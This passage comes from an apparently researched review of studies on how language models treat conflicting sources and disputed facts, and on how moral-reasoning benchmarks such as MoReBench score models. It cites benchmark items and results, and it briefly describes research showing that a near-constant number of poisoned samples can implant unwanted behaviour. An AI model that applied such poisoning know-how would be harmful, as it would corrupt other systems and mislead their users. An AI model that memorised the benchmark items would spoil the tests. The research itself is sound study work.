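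These are head-to-head scores, but each test has only one rival claim, so the problem of divided errors doesn't arise. The scores still don't show how strong the preference is, because a model that gave the newspaper version 51% of the probability every time would score 100%.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal writing because it usually agrees with the rest of their training text. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people described, they added plain documents that supported one group's version more often than the other's. The model then favoured that group's newspapers in disputes about other people, for whom each side had only one document. When both groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. The effect appeared even when both groups were issues of the same newspaper and differed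 only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

The model reversed its original preference and came to favour novels when the researchers gave the novel version nine supporting documents for every one supporting the newspaper version. Equal support removed the preference.

A model can learn to give more weight to sources that agree with most of its other training text, whether or not that text is right. If this also happens in pretraining, which Li and colleagues lacked the resources to test, a school of thought that holds the minority view on many topics might get less weight even on a topic where it has good support. A source's formality should matter less in academic disputes, since both sides write papers, but it could matter a great deal when one side publishes in journals and the other mostly on social media.

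### Whether the losing answer disappears

As a false answer becomes more common in the training documents, a model may become less certain, or it may simply switch answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied this by further training Qwen2.5, a family of open pretrained models, on documents about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. Some documents gave the true answer and others gave a plausible false one.

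When 10% of the documents were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the documents were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The share of responses that matched neither answer stayed at roughly 25–35%, so the false answers mostly replaced true ones. The models also tended to switch suddenly, after a long period in which their preference hardly changed.

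The models didn't simply reproduce the even split, probably because the true answers had already appeared many times in their pretraining data, whereas Krestnikov's models were trained from scratch. The results also don't show that models can't express doubt about a disputed fact, because the category for unclear answers included malformed responses as well as indecisive ones. The training documents also contained no statement that the answer was in dispute.

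The original answer can also remain in the model. Davidson and colleagues found that models accepted both answers after further training replaced one with another. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for where in the model such rival answers compete. They trained four open models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model without the contradictory biographies.

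A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict after each one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became more certain of their answers through the middle layers. From about layer 40, the copy trained without contradictions kept becoming more certain, while the other became less certain as the rival answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern. Churina and colleagues also found that false documents affected mainly the late layers.

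Pham and colleagues then tried to change which answer the model gave. They identified attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another, that supported the answer it hadn't given. Strengthening the signal from those heads switched the answer in 84–99% of cases involving invented people, but only 48–78% of cases in DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts, some of which change over time or are disputed. Even the DynamicQA conflicts were partly artificial, since the researchers created the contradictory passages by replacing the original fact with an alternative from the dataset.

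They found no single mechanism that handled every conflict. They think the model retrieves the two answers through separate mechanisms, and that the prompt determines which is stronger. If so, a model that has learned both positions could switch between them when a user rephrases a question. The evidence is only suggestive, because their search was coarse and limited to attention heads.

### The number of documents or their share

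If the number of documents on each side of a dispute grows at the same rate, the minority side's share stays the same. More text then helps a model learn the minority account only if the number of documents supporting it matters as well as their share.

Some experiments suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about the same number of altered examples could implant an unwanted behaviour even when the amount of normal data grew a hundredfold. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a set of Wikipedia facts for a fixed number of steps, while other text reduced those facts' share of the training data from 80% to 2.5%. The model recalled the facts as well at 2.5% as at 80%.

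But small models may need a large share as well. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times, but above 30% it began to learn them. The researchers argue that a small model has limited capacity and reduces its prediction loss most by using it to learn the patterns in web text. Larger models could learn the biographies from a smaller share.

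The kind of text around a claim may matter too. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean number sequences to a fixed number of altered examples strengthened the effect of those examples, while adding general instructions weakened it.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because they concern a claim's share of the whole corpus, whereas a dispute depends on the claim's share of the text about one question. Adding a cookery article reduces the many-worlds interpretation's share of the corpus, but it doesn't support the Copenhagen interpretation. For models with enough capacity, unrelated text may therefore do little harm, while text that supports a rival answer does a lot. Krestnikov's results and those of Churina and colleagues show the effect of rival text.

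*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a claim's share of the text about one subject. Each invented person had the same total number of sentences, but some had more sentences linking them to an institution. When a test question mentioned the institution, the models favoured the person with the stronger link more as the difference in these sentences grew. This happened in all nine runs, though the effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral as in Llama. However, the facts didn't contradict each other, and raising a link's share also raised its number of sentences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of share from that of number.

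Experiments that teach models false facts have a similar problem, because they didn't count how many pretraining documents contradicted the new claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted false claims 8% of the time after training on one document per claim, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models typically began to accept a false fact only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and that less plausible facts needed more. These experiments show that repeating a claim makes models more likely to accept it, but not how much repetition helps when the amount of opposing text grows too.

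### From invented facts to real controversies

Real controversies are closer to Krestnikov's coherent errors than to his random ones. Someone who understands the many-worlds interpretation can predict what its defenders will say about a new experiment, just as a model can learn the rule that turns a(b + c) into ab + c. That rule conflicts with ordinary arithmetic, yet the models didn't filter it out. An interpretation of quantum mechanics that fits the known results should be harder to filter out, even if it is wrong. On this evidence, pretraining would tend to make a model repeat each interpretation about as often as authors defend it, without favouring the true one.

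However, these experiments differ greatly from the training of a modern chatbot. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. His largest model had only 3.08 billion parameters, and he trained his models on narrow sets of text. The near-even result for coherent errors hardly changed between 86 million and 3.08 billion parameters, which gives some reason to expect it in larger models. The biography experiments used models already trained on ordinary text, but they added the conflicts afterwards, in short documents about fictional people.

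The training documents also differed from real writing about a dispute. Each gave one answer without mentioning any others, whereas a physicist defending many-worlds usually explains why the Copenhagen interpretation is unsatisfactory. The experiments therefore show which answer a model tends to give when the documents conflict, but not whether it could describe the conflict fairly.

Experiments that train models on contradictory claims about invented people can't show whether disagreement causes shallow reasoning. There is no reason to think an invented person was born in Toronto rather than Tokyo, so a model can learn only how often each claim appears and in what kind of document. But people give reasons for their positions on medical experiments on pigs, and a model might learn those reasons even if the people never agree.

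A model that reasons before answering might also reject a coherent error that pretraining did not remove. It could calculate 2 × (3 + 4) by adding first, get 14, and find that the false rule gives 10 instead. It has no similar calculation for choosing between the Copenhagen and many-worlds interpretations of quantum mechanics.

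## When published sources disagree about a fact, which account does a model give?

Researchers can plant contradictions in training text, but published sources also contradict each other naturally. *Blind Men and the Elephant* describes ElephantBench, a test released in August 2026 of whether models learn both sides of such contradictions. The researchers found facts on which web pages disagree and asked 32 models about them without giving the models any documents.

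One question was when Mother Teresa was born. The film site IMDb gives 26 August 1910, while a quotation website gives 27 August. Of the 32 models, 18 gave both dates, 13 gave only one, and one failed. The models that gave both usually explained that she was born on the 26th but regarded the 27th, the day of her baptism, as her true birthday.

### Building and grading the test

The researchers started with web text that a standard quality filter had rejected. Developers often repeat high-quality text during training but have less reason to repeat rejected pages, so facts from those pages are more likely to be rare in a model's training data. A language model compared pages that shared a topic or a name and marked pairs with incompatible claims about the same fact. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 of these conflicts. Half of the questions named their subject, and the other half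 described it, for example as the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity.

Most of these questions failed later checks. One language model checked whether the original pages supported each answer, and another searched the web for independent support from authoritative sources such as Wikipedia. Human reviewers then removed questions with mistaken identities or unsupported answers. The remaining 1,094 questions come from only 402 separate conflicts, so many of them cover the same disagreement.

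The models were instructed to give every value they recalled if reputable sources differed, and to mention the disagreement. If they recalled only one value, they were to give that one, and if they recalled none, they were to report that. One-sided answers are therefore more informative here than in an ordinary chat, where a person who asks for a date of birth probably wants one date.

GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers. It marked recall as complete if an answer contained all the accepted values and nothing that contradicted them, partial if it contained only some of them, and failed if it contained none or presented a wrong value as correct. Human graders agreed with these grades for 90–93% of the answers they checked from four leading models.

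### One account without the other

The table shows results for some of the models. The last column is the number of complete answers divided by the total number of complete and partial answers, so it leaves out failures.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed | Complete, as a share of successful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% | 51.5% |
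| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% | 8.8% |

The three best models almost always gave at least one correct account, but they gave both only about half the time. They would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that accepted either one.

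When the Qwen3.5 models recalled anything, the larger ones were more likely to recall both accounts. Partial recall, where a model gives only one account, still rises with size, from 17.00% to 59.23%. This is because failed recall falls from 81.35% to 8.50%, and the largest model gave one account on many questions that the smallest had failed. The best models from other developers gave fewer partial answers than the largest Qwen3.5.

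Scarcity alone could produce figures like these. Suppose a model recalls the better-known account of a fact 95% of the time and, independently, the lesser-known one 55% of the time. It would give both accounts on 0.95 × 0.55 = 52% of questions, neither on 0.05 × 0.45 = 2%, and only one on the other 45% or so. Those are almost exactly Kimi K3's results. The match is only weak evidence for scarcity, because two adjustable recall rates can fit many sets of results, but it shows that a model can often give only one account even if the accounts don't compete.

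### Accounts that a model knows but leaves out

The models had learned some of the accounts they left out. Reasoning before answering raised complete recall by 14 points, to 45%, for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 13 points for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Reasoning adds no documents, so these models must have already stored at least part of the extra information. Calderon and colleagues found the same for rare but undisputed facts.

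Reasoning helped the Qwen3.5 models much less. Those with at least 9 billion parameters gained between 0.7 and 4.4 points, while the two smallest got slightly worse. Without reasoning, the smallest model answered that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass was born in 1818 and mentioned that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning, it again answered 1818 but falsely claimed that biographies and official records consistently confirmed the date.

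Different models also missed different accounts. On 81.2% of the questions, at least one of the 32 models gave both accounts. On the other 206 questions (18.8%), none did. One of these was how many votes in favour a New Zealand marriage bill received at its first reading, which news reports gave as either 78 or 80. Another was when the video game *Kingdom Hearts Re:coded* came out in Europe. One site gave 14 January 2011 for Europe, and another gave 11 January for "the west". "The west" could reasonably mean North America, so not all of these shared failures show a gap in knowledge.

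### How exposure affects the answer

To see whether scarce text explains the missing accounts, the researchers counted the documents that supported each side of a conflict, leaving out those they had used to write the question. As with the trivia questions that Kandpal and colleagues studied, more documents generally went with better recall. But here there were two counts for each question, one for the dominant account and one for the minority account, so the researchers estimated their effects together:

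share of models with a given outcome = α + β₁ × dominant exposure + β₂ × minority exposure + error

They fitted this equation three times, once each for complete, partial and failed recall. Exposure is the logarithm of one plus the number of documents, measured in standard deviations from the average, so a one-unit rise multiplies the count (plus one) by a constant factor. Each coefficient measures how the outcome differs across questions as the number of documents for one account rises and the number for the other stays the same.

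The first two rows of the table give their estimates in percentage points. The last row adds them together.

| Increase of one standard deviation | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant account only | −4.01 | +14.18 | −10.17 |
| Minority account only | +15.13 | −15.41 | +0.28 |
| Both accounts | +11.12 | −1.23 | −9.89 |

Each row adds up to zero because every answer is complete, partial or failed, so a gain in one column has to come from the others.

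The minority row favours the scarcity explanation. When more documents support the minority account, more models give both accounts and fewer give only one, while the failure rate hardly changes. One would expect this if models leave out the minority account because their training data contains too little about it.

However, adding documents that support the minority account also increases its share of the text. If 100 documents support one date and 10 support another, adding 10 more for the second date doubles the model's exposure to it and raises its share from 9% to 17%. The minority row alone can't show which change matters.

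In the dominant row, the minority account has the same number of documents but a smaller share of the total, and complete recall is about 4 points lower. If only the number of documents mattered, adding text for the dominant account shouldn't lower complete recall and might even raise it, since a complete answer needs both accounts. Some of the models' one-sidedness may therefore come from the dominant account crowding out the other.

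Competition between the accounts looks like the smaller effect. If only their shares of the text mattered, extra documents for the dominant account should do roughly as much harm as extra minority documents do good, but the estimates are 4 points of harm and 15 of benefit. Increasing both together should also make no difference, but it is associated with 11 points more complete recall and 10 points fewer failures. This is close to the comparison that would separate the two explanations, where a dispute gets much more text but the split between accounts stays the same. It differs because a one-standard-deviation increase may multiply one account's documents more than the other's, and because the regression compares different questions rather than one question before and after an increase.

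The 4-point drop is also uncertain. The researchers list no standard errors with these estimates, and many of the questions share a conflict, so the data contain less independent information than the count of 1,094 questions suggests. The drop might also come from models rightly leaving out accounts that a few pages support against thousands. Such accounts are often mistakes, and the instructions asked about disagreement between reputable sources.

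Developers rarely disclose what they train on, so the researchers counted documents in a public collection of web text, which may differ from any given model's training data. Well-known subjects also tend to have more text of every kind. Complete recall averaged 38.7% for questions about people, organisations and events, but only 6.2% for consumer products, perhaps because developers repeat Wikipedia articles in training. The regression therefore shows that exposure and recall are correlated, but not that adding documents would improve a model's answers.

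### Disputes that people write about

Complete recall also varied with the type of conflict. Averaged over all 32 models, it was 38.9% when sources used different measurements or estimates, 30.5% when they used different definitions or scopes, and about 18% when they differed over timing or simply contradicted each other.

One possible reason is that people write about some disagreements and not others. Thirty of the 32 models gave both 50 million and more than 100 million as death tolls for the 1918 flu pandemic, and 23 reported both views on whether the Little Ice Age was global or regional. But none gave both 1974 and 1976 for the founding of Grameen Bank, or both 1975 and 1978 for Mary Leakey's discovery of fossil footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania. Articles about the 1918 pandemic often give a range of estimates, so a model can learn from one page that the number is uncertain. An article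 about Grameen Bank probably gives only one founding year, so a model would have to combine several pages to learn that sources disagree.

If this is right, text about the disagreement itself matters most. A lack of such text would be a shortage of training data, but collecting more pages that each give one founding year wouldn't fix it. The researchers counted the documents for each account but not those that mention both, so their data don't test this idea.

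### Errors and live disputes

Many of the conflicts in ElephantBench are not disputes between informed people. One published question has two birth dates for Leo Tolstoy, 28 August and 9 September 1828, which are the same day in the old Russian calendar and the modern one. Another accepts Honolulu and Mombasa as Barack Obama's birthplace. A model that gives only Honolulu is right, but under the grading rules its answer is incomplete because it omits the false rumour about Mombasa. The researchers acknowledge that an accepted answer may reflect a source's error or misinformation.

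Some questions also reveal that sources disagree, although the researchers' instructions for writing them forbade this. One version of the Obama question asks about "sources that dispute the standard biographical record". The pair of numbers counted as correct also varies among several questions about the 1918 pandemic. A model that answered 50 million and 100 million would get full marks on one of them but partial marks on another, where the correct answer is listed as 20 million and 50 million.

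These flaws make the best models' 50% complete recall hard to interpret, because some of their partial answers omit an account that a user would want and others omit only a typing error. The test also includes few questions that people argue about for years, such as how to interpret quantum mechanics. Plenty has usually been written in support of the minority account on such questions, so scarcity of text might matter less than it does for a bank's founding year.

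### Giving the model both sides

If a model leaves out an account because too little of its training data covered it, putting that account in the prompt should help. *WikiContradict* (2024) reports an early test of this, using 253 contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged. Models given the conflicting passages often struggled to identify and handle the contradiction. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) found that models also often handled conflicts between search results badly. Telling the models to reason about possible conflicts made their answers significantly better, but left a lot of room for improvement.

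Neither finding shows how much the documents helped. To measure that, researchers have to ask the same questions with and without the documents, as Xu, Qi and colleagues did in *DEBATEQA* (2026). They collected 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality, and recorded several viewpoints on each from pages on trusted web domains. They then tested 12 models, the newest from 2024.

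Even without a hint that a question was debatable, the models' answers usually acknowledged a debate. By one automatic grader's count, the share that did ranged from 72% for Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, to 95% for GPT-4o. The models differed more in how well they covered the viewpoints. Xu and colleagues measured coverage by giving each answer to a small language model and checking how well it could then predict the text of the recorded viewpoints. They scored this with perplexity, which falls as predictions improve, so a lower score means better coverage.

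Five of the models answered 100 questions under three conditions: without documents, with ordinary search results, and with documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected while alternating between searching and reasoning. The table gives each model's score without documents and how much each kind of document changed it. A negative change means better coverage.

| Model | Score without documents | Change with search results | Change with documents picked during reasoning |
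|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.02 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.63 | −0.51 | −0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | +0.46 | +0.44 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.79 | +2.17 | +1.50 |
| Phi-3 mini | 4.82 | +2.19 | +2.04 |

The documents improved the two commercial models' coverage but worsened the three small open models' coverage. A shortage of text can't explain why more text made answers worse. The small models may have had trouble with long, partly irrelevant material, or they may have followed the documents and dropped viewpoints they would otherwise have mentioned.

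Limiting the search to trusted domains improved all five scores slightly. But Xu and colleagues graded the models against viewpoints they had recorded from the same domains, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the models the pages that contained those viewpoints.

Asking models for comprehensive answers improved their scores more than supplying documents did. On a sample of 200 questions, a prompt that did this improved GPT-4o mini's score from 3.91 to 2.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.63 to 3.14. A more detailed prompt brought Claude's down to 2.35. The models had evidently learned many of the viewpoints that they left out of their ordinary answers. Length may account for some of the gain, since a longer answer has more room for the recorded viewpoints. GPT-4o, which scored best in the main test, averaged 434 tokens per answer, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored much worse,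 averaged 141. But a model can't fill a longer answer with viewpoints it never learned, so too little training data seems to be a minor cause of one-sidedness on these widely discussed questions.

### One-sided claims from two-sided evidence

Newer models also make contested claims when they are given the opposing evidence. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) used 100 controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, from an existing dataset that pairs each question with web passages giving conflicting answers. The researchers gave the passages to GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B, and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject. A language model then split each report into individual claims and compared every claim with every passage. A claim counted as conflicted if at least one passage supported it and at least one contradicted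 it.

With a plain prompt, 51–54% of the claims were conflicted. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this by one or two percentage points. With a longer prompt that gave detailed rules for attributing claims and noting disagreement, the share was 50–56%, and Qwen3-32B's reports were worse than with the plain prompt.

The models tended to side with the majority of the passages. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, an average of about 15% of the passages relevant to a claim contradicted it. Only about half of the claims were conflicted, so the average for those can't have been much above 28%. These percentages are low partly because the method counts a passage as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it.

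The method can also penalise a fair report. Suppose a model writes that one study found infinite scrolling helpful and another found it harmful. If the program splits this into two claims, each claim contradicts the other study, so both count as conflicted. Liu and colleagues think this may be why the detailed rules didn't help, and they call the results "suggestive rather than conclusive". The results don't establish that half of what these models write is one-sided.

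In a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions with known answers, the researchers told models which of their claims the documents disputed and let them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only instructed to consider the evidence. The other three models scored only about one percentage point higher with the feedback than with that kind of instruction. The feedback also sometimes made answers worse. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents claimed that chewing it was illegal too.

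A measure that doesn't depend on splitting an answer into claims also shows uneven use of evidence. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, had seven models summarise passages with opposing views. They estimated how much each passage contributed to the summary by removing passages and measuring how far this lowered the probability a separate small model gave the summary. Scores run from 0, if all the passages contributed equally, to 100, if only one contributed. GPT-5 scored 29.8 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 31.0. With only two passages, a score of 30 would mean that one contributed 65% and the other 35%.

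Yang and colleagues found that models favoured passages that came earlier in the prompt. When the passages described different things that shared a name, the first one contributed 69% of the evidence in summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A shortage of training data can't explain this preference, because the prompt contains all the passages. Disagreement within the training data can't explain it either, because a passage's position in the prompt is unrelated to how many training documents agree with it. Some one-sidedness therefore comes from how models process a prompt.

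A model can also detect a conflict without reporting it. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) two documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It did so in only 35.3% of cases. They then took 109 questions on which it had ignored the instruction and strengthened internal signals they had linked to reporting conflicts. With the same documents and instruction, the model now acknowledged the disagreement on 46 of the 109 questions.

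## Do models reason badly about moral disputes, or are they scored badly?

Suppose a model knows exactly how people divide on two moral questions. They split 60% to 40% on the first and 95% to 5% on the second. For each question, a researcher picks one person at random and checks whether the model gives that person's answer. The model does best by giving the majority's answer, which will be right 60% of the time on the first question and 95% on the second. No model can do better without knowing something about the person picked.

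The 35-point gap comes entirely from disagreement among people, since the model's knowledge is perfect in both cases. A model with the same knowledge that drew its answers at random in proportion to the split would score lower, at 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% and 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. So when a model is less accurate on divisive questions, researchers can't conclude that it reasons worse about them until they compare its score with the highest possible score.

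### Four ways to score an answer

One alternative is to score models against the majority label, the answer most people gave. The model that always gives this answer then scores 100% on both questions. But this method counts the 40% as mistaken, and on a close question, replacing a few voters could reverse the label.

Another option is to compare the model's spread of answers with the human one. One simple measure, overlap, takes the smaller of the model's share and the human share for each answer and adds up the results. The table gives three models' scores on the 60/40 question.

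| How the model answers | Accuracy against one random person | Accuracy against the majority label | Overlap with the human split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Gives the answers in a 60/40 ratio | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| Gives each answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The model that always gives the majority answer comes first on two measures and last on the third. The model that gives each answer half the time gets 90% overlap without using any information about the question, so high overlap on close questions is weak evidence of knowledge.

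Researchers can also score open-ended answers for coverage, or how many of the positions people hold they include, as Xu and colleagues did with debatable questions. Coverage doesn't penalise a model for disagreement among people, but a bare list of positions can score well. Graders can instead use a rubric to check whether an answer contains particular steps, such as identifying who a decision would harm, so good arguments for opposite conclusions can both get high marks. However, the scores depend heavily on who wrote the criteria and how strictly they worded them.

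### Predicting one person's verdict

In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) had models predict the verdicts of the eight most active commenters on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they behaved badly. For each commenter, the models predicted whether that person found the behaviour acceptable.

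Their method, SOLAR, infers from a person's past comments which values they tend to put first, such as respect for boundaries over social expectations. It then gives GPT-4o the five most relevant examples. The researchers scored the predictions with macro F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight even if one is rarer. Random guessing would score roughly 50.

SOLAR scored 78.1 on the whole test set but 60.6 on controversial situations, where the forum's most common verdict had less than 70% support. These situations made up about 45% of the test set, so SOLAR probably scored well above 78 on the rest.

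The table shows how the score changed with what GPT-4o knew about the person.

| Examples given to GPT-4o | All situations | Controversial situations |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's comments | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| The person's own comments, picked at random | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The person's value choices in relevant conflicts (SOLAR) | 78.1 | 60.6 |

Given other people's comments, GPT-4o still did fairly well overall, presumably because most people agree about many everyday situations. On controversial situations, it did little better than guessing. Information about the person added 8 points on those, compared with 6 overall. This fits the scoring ceiling, because when people disagree, a model needs information about the person whose verdict it is predicting.

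The ceiling can't explain all the remaining errors, because a person's verdict could in principle be predicted from their history even when the forum splits evenly. GPT-4o may have misjudged people's values, or the commenters may have been inconsistent. Lee and Goldwasser didn't test how well a human reader could predict the same verdicts. They did train RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, on each person's verdicts, and it scored 60.0 on the controversial situations, almost as high as SOLAR. Using a more capable model therefore helped little on this task, and the low score is poor evidence that GPT-4o reasons badly about morality.

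### Grading the reasoning

MoReBench, a benchmark released in 2025, grades moral reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas and more than 23,000 criteria written by experts. In one dilemma, an AI tutor at a chess academy has to decide whether to give fewer move suggestions because its best students have come to depend on them. One criterion awards two points for reasoning that connects this dependence to worse tournament results.

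Each criterion has a weight between −3 and 3, and negative weights mark things that good reasoning avoids. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, decides whether the text meets each criterion. Ignoring the signs of the weights, the score works out as

score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria satisfied) / (total weight of all criteria)

A text satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what the criterion describes. If a dilemma had criteria weighted 3, 2 and −1, a model that satisfied the first and third but not the second would score 100 × (3 + 1) / 6, or about 67.

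The designers also checked whether the rubrics favoured one side. Experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored 53 and 55, which is not a significant difference. So reasoning can be graded even when people disagree about the verdict.

The table gives the average share of criteria that 14 models satisfied. A thinking trace is the text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer.

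| Aspect of the reasoning | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear process | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Logical process | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1% | 85.1% |

Models did best at avoiding harmful recommendations and worst at logical process, which includes making reasonable trade-offs between conflicting considerations. The designers suggest that this reflects developers' emphasis on preventing harm. However, some of the difference may come from the scoring. Negative criteria are a natural way to score whether a model avoids harmful recommendations, and an empty response would satisfy every negative criterion.

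The low scores for thinking traces are also hard to interpret, because developers of closed models usually release only summaries of the traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 26.9% of the logical-process criteria in its traces but 67.5% in its final answers. Its full reasoning may have included steps that the summary left out.

The designers also compared the scores with user preferences and with results on a broad exam of expert knowledge, competition mathematics and coding. For final answers, the correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.429. They concluded that ability in these areas doesn't strongly predict moral reasoning. But with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.429 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the data can't rule out a strong relationship.

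Length also complicates the scores, since a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest on thinking traces, and the designers suggest that smaller models write out steps that larger ones can skip. When the designers corrected the scores for length, the largest model came first in most of the families.

A smaller set of 150 examples tested whether models could reason within a named moral theory. The final answers scored highest on Kant's duty-based ethics (77.4) and Bentham's utilitarianism (76.0), which judges acts by the happiness they produce. They scored lowest on David Gauthier's contractarianism (68.8), which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. The designers suggest that the gap could come from post-training or from academics writing more about the first two theories, which would fit the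 scarcity explanation. They didn't count documents about each theory, so their results can't distinguish between these causes.

### Giving models the philosophers' task

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, a reply to MoReBench, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that models score low on the benchmark largely because of how it questions and grades them. They point out that an open-ended answer is unlikely to mention every relevant consideration, and that leaving one out doesn't show that the model is unaware of it. They therefore had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the human experts had done. GPT-OSS-120B then judged how many of the human rubric's points appeared in the model's rubric.

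On 100 dilemmas, rubrics written by three leading models captured 83.6–89.0% of the human content, while the same models' open-ended answers scored 68.2–71.9. Rubrics written by four small models captured 81.2–86.2%, although those models' open-ended answers scored only 53.5–58.4. Even the rubrics from Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, captured 81.2%.

These results suggest that models leave out considerations they could list in a different task, much as they left out known birth dates and viewpoints in the tests of published disagreements. A lack of training text about these considerations is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models omit them. But Zhu and Lazar changed the grading as well as the task. The grader checked whether a rubric expressed the same underlying moral point as a criterion, which is a looser test than whether an answer fully met that criterion. The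 small models also scored high, possibly because generic criteria, such as considering everyone affected, match a large part of any human rubric. Grading each rubric against a different dilemma would show how large that part is.

The models' rubrics also contained points that the human ones lacked. Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics by 11 models with the human rubrics on the 100 dilemmas whose human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content. Across all the comparisons, they counted 5,748 points found only in a model's rubric, 2.26 times the 2,542 found only in the human one.

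In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write about a beloved band after credible allegations of misconduct against its singer. Only the human rubric included the possibilities that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the other band members may be blameless. Consulting an editor and recognising that an investigation was still under way appeared only in GPT-5.4's rubric.

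This difference was common. The models' extra points included 2,559 about practical wisdom or framing, compared with 542 in the human rubrics. The numbers about consequences were nearly equal (878 and 917). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some philosophers wouldn't count advice on how to reason as a moral consideration. Without the practical wisdom category, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The model rubrics also had more room for unique points because they were longer, with about 27 criteria per dilemma compared with 23 in the human rubrics.

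### Rewriting the criteria

Zhu and Lazar also found that human-written criteria were harder to meet than model-written criteria on the same point. In one dilemma, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. The human criterion required an answer to assess honestly whether a small dormitory room was suitable and humane for a large, active dog. GPT-5.4's version required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether dormitory or campus life would suit it. The same answer met GPT-5.4's criterion but failed the human one. Across 5,181 matched pairs, answers met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the model-written ones.

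Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe something that most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite those that seemed too specific. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. Together, the two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Both reviewers were among the models that Zhu and Lazar scored. There is little sign that they favoured themselves, since GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.3, against an average of 18.4. They might still have favoured the kind of answer that language models tend to write. When three models judged which criteria were general enough, all three rated the human-written criteria lower than the model-written ones, but no humans judged the same criteria.

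A more serious concern is that some of the new criteria are substantively easier to meet. One original criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist unsure how to proceed. The new version only requires the answer to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. This is fairer to answers that take a different approach, but it no longer requires a specific insight that a thoughtful answer might contain.

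With the rewritten rubrics, Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either small models handle these dilemmas about as well as leading ones, or the new rubrics don't capture the difference. MoReBench collected human reasoning of low, medium and high quality to check that its original rubrics distinguished between them. Scoring those texts with the new rubrics would help settle the question. If the low-quality reasoning also scored close to 90, the rewrite would have made the test too easy.

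### Which claims hold up

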